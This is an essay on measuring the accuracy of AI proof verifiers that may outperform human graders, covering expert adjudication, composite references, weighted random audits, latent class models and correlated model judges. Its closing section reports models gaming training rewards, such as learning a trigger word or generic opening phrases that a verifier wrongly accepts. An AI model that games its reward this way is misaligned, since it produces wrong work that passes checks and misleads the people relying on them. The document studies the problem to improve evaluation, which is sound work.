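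At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 proofs that the experts considered valid. Kong and colleagues classify 94 of these rejections as over-strict. The model often rejected proofs for omissions that are customary in mathematics, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, most of which contained reasoning errors such as unjustified leaps or false claims. Making the model generally stricter or more lenient would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

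The figure of 94 out of 95 may make the experts look more reliable than they were. The analysis takes the expert label as correct and classifies the model's reasons for rejecting a valid proof as over-strictness, a mismatch in interpretation or "other". No category is meant for a rejection that was correct because the expert had missed an error. In the physics audits, reviewers could attribute a disagreement to a fault in the benchmark, and they often did. Most of the 94 rejections were probably pedantic, but finding out how many would require a fresh ruling on each objection.

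To decide whether a verifier's strictness is an error, an expert should judge separately whether its objection is true and whether it matters under the test's standard. Suppose the corrected cosine solution uses cos θ = cos(360° − θ) without proof, and a verifier objects to the missing proof. The objection is true, but it would be pedantic in a competition and decisive on an exam question that asks students to derive the identity. If the verifier instead claimed that the identity is false, it would be wrong under any standard.

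A strict verifier makes an error when it rejects something that the test's rules, fixed in advance, allow. If nobody fixed the rules, the expert's ruling creates a standard that the verifier could not have applied, and counting the case as the verifier's mistake measures a difference in taste. Such cases are better reported separately. Theoria's "pedantry filter" is meant to make this distinction automatically, overruling a rejection only if every objection in it is cosmetic. But the filter is also a language model, and Saldivar and Slivinski list dismissing a real objection among the ways their system can fail.

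Written rules may not be enough to settle disagreements, because graders may not apply them exactly as written. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), models graded more than 1,300 university-level proofs under two sets of rules. The first set allows steps that any specialist would find trivial. The second follows a particular course and penalizes advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's grades correlated about as well with the human grades under the first set (0.69) as under the second (0.67). The human graders were supposed to use only the first, more permissive set, but they still took off many points when a proof replaced its central argument with an advanced theorem.

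The direction of the disagreement also varied by field. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to the models deducting points for missing routine steps in standard integrals, which specialists leave out. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the human ones, probably more because it missed errors than because of a difference in taste. An adjudicator who reviewed conflicts in only one of these fields would conclude that models are pedantic or that they are careless, depending on the field.

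### When two people grade the same proof

Researchers can also settle disagreements between people before any verifier is involved. QEDBench assigned each problem to two independent experts whenever possible, and a third ruled on their disagreements. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had more than one expert grade 41% of the 435 model-written competition proofs in ProofBench, and the graders resolved their differences by discussion.

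Double grading shares a weakness with discrepant analysis, since it misses any error that both graders make. But it doesn't favor the verifier, because the verifier's verdicts don't affect which labels are rechecked. This is a strong reason to resolve human disagreements and finalize the labels before running the verifier.

ProofBench's grades also give an idea of how much disagreement to expect from competent people. On its scale from 0 to 7, graders of the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Even a one-point difference can change whether a proof passes, because a 5 and a 6 are on opposite sides of the pass mark that Grayzel used. The other 59% of the proofs had only one grader. When a verifier conflicts with one of those grades, we should expect the human grade to be wrong more often than when two graders had already agreed.

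### Five flags, all of them real

If people check only what a verifier flags, they can estimate its precision but not its recall. For example, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez had AI check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026). It flagged mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed that all five were real.

One flag concerned a 2023 paper he had co-written. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem describes certain sets incorrectly, although the theorem itself still seems to hold. His co-author had told him about the same mistake a few months earlier, which is unusually good confirmation because a person had found the error without the model's help.

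Five out of five is an observed precision of 100%, though with so few flags the true precision could be as low as about 50%. Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges that he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, so its recall could be almost anything. It found half the mistakes if the papers contained 10, but only a tenth if they contained 50. Checking a specific flag can take minutes, but measuring recall would require someone to check the unflagged papers too, and he estimates that certifying every proof in a single paper could take weeks.

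This difference in cost explains why many studies adjudicate only the errors the verifier flags, or only the cases where it disagrees with the human labels. A verifier that flags only a few obvious errors will look excellent in such a review.

### What the expert knows and sees

An adjudicator has to be better than the people who wrote the labels, at least on the disputed items, and fewer people qualify as the problems get harder. For one disputed item in Omni-MATH-2, GPT-5 gave the smallest integer not below n(n + 1)/3, while the key gave the sum of the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1 for every i from 1 to n. The mathematicians showed that the two are equal with help from a group of language models that included GPT-5. The help did little harm in this case because people can check the resulting proof, whereas a vote among the models would have had GPT-5 judging its own answer.

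It is also hard to decide whether the expert should see the verifier's argument. Without it, the expert may overlook the same subtle error as the original graders, but seeing it may lead the expert to accept a persuasive but false objection. Suppose that a verifier flags 100 solutions that human graders had passed, and that 50 of the flags are right. An expert who doesn't see the arguments, and who finds 60% of the real flaws and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound solutions, would confirm about 33 flags, which understates the verifier's accuracy. An expert who reads the arguments might recognize 95% of the real flaws but also accept 20% of the false objections, and would confirm about 58 flags, which overstates it.

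Researchers could measure the second effect by mixing in objections they know to be false and counting how many the expert accepts. They should also ask the expert to judge the verifier's stated reason, not just its verdict. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench, but this fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' account. Some of the unmatched explanations may describe real errors that the experts didn't list, which is another reason to have someone read them.

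A checkable counterexample avoids much of this difficulty, because the expert no longer has to trust the verifier or be cleverer than it. Another problem in Omni-MATH-2 asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × 17. Anyone who checks this arithmetic can see that the key is incomplete.

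This works for famous problems too. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture first appeared in July 2026 in a post on X, and several mathematicians soon verified it independently, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. It sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

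2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), as a reader can confirm by substitution. If the conjecture were true, the map could not send any two points to the same place. The remaining check, that the map satisfies the conjecture's condition on its derivatives, is a longer but routine calculation.

Counterexamples have also exposed errors in the published literature. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math gave counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups. Bernstein, a cryptographer, includes them in a list of mistakes in published proofs.

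However, a counterexample, like a refutation in Lean, can show that a claim is false but not that the argument for a true claim is faulty. A test that accepted only objections with counterexamples would have very reliable labels but would leave out many of the errors that proof verifiers are supposed to find.

Even when a counterexample is valid, it may be unclear whether the flaw should count as an error. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026) summarizes a survey in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from papers on the preprint server arXiv and searched for explicit counterexamples. The researchers sorted the verified counterexamples by severity. An "edge" case refutes the theorem's literal wording, but the author's intention is clear, as when a theorem fails only for the empty set. A minor error has a simple fix, and a major error requires reworking a central claim.

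| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The share of older papers with an error is 64% if edge cases count as errors and 36% if they do not. A verifier that flagged every edge case would look very precise if they count, but otherwise those flags would be false positives. The survey also suggests that Castillo-Ramirez's AI missed many errors. At the survey's 36% rate, about 13 of three dozen papers would have a minor or major error, but he found five such papers. The comparison is rough because the papers, models and instructions all differed.

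The drop in major errors is based on only two papers in the later group, but minor errors also became rarer. Gehrunger thinks many authors now run an AI check and fix what it finds before they post a paper. Another possible explanation he mentions is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may be worse at finding errors in such work. The number of confirmed counterexamples depends both on how many errors the papers contain and on how many of them the model can find, so we can't tell from the survey which of the two has fallen.

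## How can several imperfect references be combined into one fair score?

Expert rulings, proof checkers, tests and injected errors all leave some errors uncounted, so none is enough on its own to score a verifier that may be better than people. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, argued that medical researchers can choose between a new test and the current standard without a perfect reference if they have a "fair umpire", a third test that can distinguish sick patients from healthy ones and isn't biased towards either of the other two.

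### The fair umpire

The first of Glasziou and colleagues' three principles is to look at the cases where the two tests disagree. For a verifier, these are the cases where it disagrees with the human labels, and reliable rulings on them can show whether the verifier or the labels are more accurate.

The second principle is that the umpire has to be fair but not perfect. Suppose an umpire rules correctly on a share a of the conflicts, whichever side is right, and the verifier is right in a share w of them. Then on average

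share of rulings for the verifier = a·w + (1 − a)·(1 − w)

If a is above one half, this share is above one half exactly when w is, so a fair umpire's mistakes make the difference between the verifier and the graders look smaller but don't reverse it. Verifier A, the perfect one, was right in all 95 of its conflicts with the graders. An umpire that is right 80% of the time would rule for A in about 76 of them, so A would still win clearly. Verifier B, which mostly copies its graders, was right in 15 of 30 conflicts, and the same umpire would rule for B in about 15, which is still a tie.

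An unfair umpire can make B look better than graders who are equally accurate. Suppose B and the graders are each right in 15 of the 30 conflicts, and the umpire is a language model similar to B. It rules for B in 90% of the conflicts where B is right and 40% of those where B is wrong. The umpire is then right in 75% of the conflicts, but it rules for B in an average of 19.5 of the 30.

The third principle is that an umpire can be another test, exposure to a cause of the disease, or a consequence, such as the course of the disease or the patient's response to treatment. For a verifier, the closest equivalent of a consequence is what happens when someone repairs the step it flagged. In the cosine solution, replacing the false identity changes the answer from 28 to 152. A calculator gives about −0.883 for both cos 568° and cos 152°, but +0.883 for cos 28°. This comparison settles the conflict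 without anyone having to judge the argument. For code, the equivalent is to change only the flagged line and rerun a failed test.

If repairing a flagged step leaves the answer unchanged, that is weaker evidence about whether the flag was right. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, and the answer is still 1/4 after the repair, although the flag was right. The verifier's own repair may also fix some other error, so someone else should write the repair and change other steps only where they depend on the repaired one.

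Medicine has no settled procedure for replacing a reference. In a review published in August 2026, *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies and included only 13. Six of these established a reference for a specific condition, and five of the six combined several tests.

### Composite references

A composite reference combines several imperfect tests under a fixed rule. The RAPTOR-C19 trial used one to evaluate rapid Covid-19 tests in Britain. Its protocol, *Rapid community point-of-care testing for COVID-19 (RAPTOR-C19)* (Nicholson, Hayward and colleagues, 2021), describes a plan to combine antibody tests, patients' own reports, records of hospital stays and deaths, and other test results. A bad swab could cause errors in both a rapid test and a PCR test, but it can't affect antibodies in a later blood sample.

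Nicholson, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19*, scored two rapid tests against PCR in 663 participants. They used the composite reference only where a rapid test and PCR disagreed. Their counts imply 64 such participants, but additional information was available in only 14 cases, and it supported PCR in 12 of them. They kept PCR as the reference for the main scores, which avoided the bias of discrepant analysis.

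They also adjusted the scores statistically, assuming that PCR detects about 97% of infections and correctly clears about 99% of uninfected people. This raised one rapid test's recall from 84.0% to 85.0% and the other's from 76.5% to 77.4%. The adjustment was small because PCR was much more accurate than the tests being scored. We can't expect the adjustment to be as small for a verifier that is more accurate than its graders.

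Researchers should set the rule for combining references before they see the verifier's verdicts. The *Multi-center clinical evaluation of the Panther Fusion SARS-CoV-2/Flu A/B/RSV assay* did this for a laboratory test. A sample counted as positive for Covid-19 if two of three other tests were positive, and negative if two were negative. The researchers excluded samples without two valid, matching results. When the new test disagreed with this composite, they investigated further but didn't use their findings to recalculate the test's scores.

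The rule for combining references affects the composite's error rates. Suppose three references each catch 80% of flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound solutions, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough, the composite catches 99.2% of flaws but wrongly flags 14.3% of sound solutions. If two are needed, it catches 89.6% and wrongly flags 0.7%. But if all three miss the same flaws, the composite catches 80% under either rule, the same as each reference alone.

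A vote also makes little sense when one reference is conclusive. Two experts who passed a step shouldn't outvote a valid counterexample to it. A composite for proofs should therefore accept conclusive evidence first, such as a counterexample or a faithful formal refutation, and use votes only for the remaining items. Excluding items that no reference settles, as the Panther Fusion study did, would probably remove many of the hardest ones.

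### Sampling agreements as well as disagreements

A composite reference applied only where the verifier and its graders disagree can't reveal the errors they share. Such errors may be common if the verifier learned from human labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, but doesn't explain how the estimate was made.

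The FDA's suggestion of also reviewing a random sample of the agreements can be turned into a full procedure:

1. Sort the items into four groups by the human verdict and the verifier's verdict.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, with a known chance of selection that is never zero.
3. Have experts rule on the sampled items without seeing either verdict.
4. Weight each ruling by the inverse of the item's chance of selection. An item with a one-in-five chance stands for five items.

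The table shows how this works for Verifier C, whose F1 came out far too high after the correction for known human error rates. In this example, experts review all of C's conflicts with the graders and one in five of the agreements, their rulings are all correct, and the samples are exactly representative.

| Verdicts | Solutions | Reviewed | Weight | Found flawed | Estimated flawed in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
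| Both flag | 210 | 42 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Only C flags | 55 | 55 | 1 | 35 | 35 |
| Only the humans flag | 65 | 65 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Both pass | 670 | 134 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

An estimated 300 solutions are flawed, and C flagged 235 of them (200 + 35). Its recall is 235/300, or 78.3%, and its precision is 235/265, or 88.7%. These give the true F1 of 83.2% after 296 reviews instead of 1,000. Without the weights, the same rulings would give an F1 of 69.1%, because the sample contains far more conflicts than the full set.

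The main uncertainty comes from solutions that both sides passed. The experts found only five flaws there, and each counts five times in the estimate. Another random sample of 134 could easily contain one flaw or nine, which would put C's recall at 84% or 73%. Reviewing fewer conflicts and more agreements would therefore be better. The estimated number of flaws is most precise when each solution's chance of review is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of its group that is flawed. For C, this means reviewing conflicts at about two and a half times the rate of agreed passes, rather than five times. A small pilot sample can provide a rough value for q, which isn't known in advance.

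Experts won't be able to settle every item, and the score should reflect this. If they couldn't decide on three more of the 134 solutions, which would represent 15 solutions in the full set, C's recall would be between 74.6% and 78.3%. Random selection also makes it easier to combine references, because researchers don't choose items based on which reference is available. They can use a Lean refutation for one item, a failing test for another and an expert ruling for a third.

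*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a random human audit as the default for evaluations that rely on model judges. Its method starts with a statistical model's guess for every item and uses the audit to correct those guesses. Suppose the statistical model gives a flawed solution a 10% chance of being flawed, and the solution has a one-in-five chance of review. It counts as 0.1 flaws if it isn't reviewed and 0.1 + 5 × (1 − 0.1) = 4.6 if it is. The average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 1, which is correct even though the guess was poor. Poor guesses make the estimate more variable but don't bias it.

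In the paper's simulations, auditing a random 12% of an agent's attempts gave an estimate of its success rate that was within about 2 percentage points on average. Estimates that used judge error rates measured on other attempts were off by 8 to 19 points, depending on the number of labels. Both the simulations and the method treat expert labels as correct, so any errors that the experts share with the verifier remain uncorrected.

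Researchers also have to decide in advance when to stop reviewing items. Another simulation recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every item, and only 53.5% of runs had intervals that all contained the true value. A team that keeps reviewing until the result looks decisive therefore needs wider intervals designed for repeated checking.

### An audit of 600 solutions

In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) designed an audit of this kind for a verifier that grades solutions to university textbook exercises. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reviews each solution eight times, with a reference solution to consult, and the verifier rejects the solution if any review finds an error.

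The researchers fixed the verifier and the sampling procedure before looking at any human labels. They drew 600 solutions, 100 from each of six subjects, and aimed for equal numbers from four groups, defined by how many of the eight reviews had found no error. Mathematicians with doctorates or similar qualifications then judged the solutions without knowing the verifier's verdicts or which model had written each solution. One mathematician judged all 600, and another independently judged 180 of them. A third ruled on disagreements and on solutions that an annotator had marked impossible to judge or had judged with low confidence.

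| Reviews that found no error | Share of all solutions | Accepted by experts | Substantive error, according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% | 76.4% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% | 96.4% |

After weighting, the experts accepted 18.1% of the solutions that the verifier rejected. A plain average of the three rejected groups would have given 31%, because solutions with a single objection make up a quarter of the sample but only 7.8% of the full set. Most solutions with a single objection were good, so requiring all eight reviews to pass makes the verifier too strict in these cases.

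The first row is the most useful for finding shared errors. If the experts had reviewed only solutions on which Luna's eight reviews disagreed, they would never have seen the flawed solutions that all eight passed. These make up about 3% of all solutions and 6% of the flawed ones. If the reviews erred independently and each missed half of the flawed solutions, only 0.4% of the flawed solutions would pass all eight. Repeating the same model's review therefore helps much less than adding independent reviews would.

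The verifier agreed with the final human labels on 85.9% of solutions, while the two mathematicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. When both mathematicians rejected a solution, they named the same first error only 52.8% of the time. The audit is therefore much better evidence about overall verdicts than about error locations. The mathematicians also used the same reference solutions as the verifier, so a mistake in a reference solution could have misled both them and the verifier.

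### Estimating error rates from verdicts alone

Latent class models are statistical methods that try to do without expert rulings. They treat the true label as unknown and use the pattern of the checkers' verdicts to estimate how often each checker errs. The best-known version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, can start with the majority verdict as a provisional label for each item. It estimates every checker's error rates against these labels, uses the rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be flawed, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

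This can work because accurate checkers agree more often than chance would produce. Let p be the share of flawed solutions and J a checker's recall minus its false-flag rate. If checkers 1 and 2 err independently given the true label, then

P(both flag) − P(1 flags) × P(2 flags) = p(1 − p)·J₁·J₂

Two checkers don't provide enough information to work out their error rates. Their verdicts give three independent numbers (how often each flags, and how often both do), but there are five unknowns: p, two recalls and two false-flag rates. Three checkers produce eight possible patterns of verdicts, which give seven independent numbers, and there are seven unknowns: p, three recalls and three false-flag rates. If the checkers' errors are independent and each does better than chance, we can recover p and every error rate without any true labels.

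*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of model judges, states the assumption that the judges are independent given the item's unobserved label. This assumption fails if, for example, two human graders always give the same verdict, with the same errors as in the earlier example. If the third checker is the perfect verifier A, the statistical model can fit all the verdicts perfectly by treating the graders' verdict as the truth. It then estimates that the graders never err and that A has a recall of 87.3% and a precision of 80.0%. These are exactly A's scores against the human labels, so the method has reproduced the original problem, and the perfect fit does not reveal it.

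With four checkers, the data provide 15 independent numbers for estimating 9 unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal that the checkers' errors aren't independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) tested common ways of detecting this in medicine. Other models include terms for shared errors, but researchers often don't know which tests share errors, or whether they do so for sick patients, healthy ones or both (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*). In the simulations in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the average error of a three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent. A random human audit of 10% of the items kept the average error below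 1 point.

Model judges depart from independence by a wide margin. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It calculates the number of independent votes that k judges are worth as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step increased the correlation.

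All nine judges agreed on 319 questions, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. The Dawid–Skene method didn't solve the problem of shared errors. Its combined answers were right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote, although it did slightly better than the vote on another dataset.

However, a judge's answer is "wrong" in the main test if it differs from the majority of 100 human annotators. If the judges were all right where most people were wrong, the study would count their correct answers as shared errors. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the judges were worth about two votes on another test that didn't use these annotators' labels. None of the tasks involved checking proofs, where the correlation might be higher or lower.

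Adding more judges doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by the same measure. Other measures gave 2.3 to 6.5, depending on whether they compared the panel's average with the spread of human answers or counted how many different ways the models erred. Replacing one or two strong models with weaker ones that made different mistakes made the panel more diverse and more accurate. The references that are most accurate individually therefore don't always make the best combination.

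According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models can still choose answers without any labels by taking the most common one, but predicting how often its choices will be right requires a sample with known answers.

### Contradictory verdicts

A verifier's own verdicts can also reveal errors, as in the test with renamed variables. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a more general version, which tests models on related questions whose true answers must satisfy a known rule. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

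They applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference, so the rating shouldn't change. Across 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind, it changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A beginner can see that two such ratings are inconsistent, even though no person could say which is better.

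We can test a verifier in a similar way by giving it two solutions that reach different answers to the same problem. If the problem has only one correct answer, at least one of the solutions must be wrong. Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 such pairs and approves both solutions in 40 of them. We then know, without solving any of the problems, that it made at least 40 errors in 2,000 verdicts, an error rate of at least 2%.

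The true error rate could be much higher, because consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. A verifier that rejects every solution would never approve both solutions in a pair, and it would give the same verdict after any change of notation. Agreement between two versions of a question is especially weak evidence if the same misconception affects both.

Consistency checks are therefore best used to find items that need further review. Researchers can audit every contradictory pair and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. They shouldn't treat the results of a targeted search as an error rate. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they searched for positions likely to cause them as when they chose positions at random.

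### When the score stops applying

Even a well-designed score applies only to the kind of material the researchers sampled. This matters most when a verifier's verdicts serve as training rewards, because the answers of the model being trained change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its robustness during training.

The main reason is that a model can learn to produce the errors that a verifier accepts. Random errors often do limited harm. In one experiment, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed at 30%. But when a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another case, a model learned that its judge accepted generic opening phrases,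 and 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Such errors can be too rare to affect a verifier's score before training starts.

Verifiers may also have more trouble judging answers from stronger models. In one study, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. That study didn't involve training, and its verifier had no reference answers, so Gupta and Joshi treat a similar decline in verifiers with reference answers as a hypothesis. They recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's outputs at the start and end of training, and searching for answers that fool the verifier. A weighted audit would need a fresh sample each time, because rulings on early outputs can't show how the verifier handles later ones.
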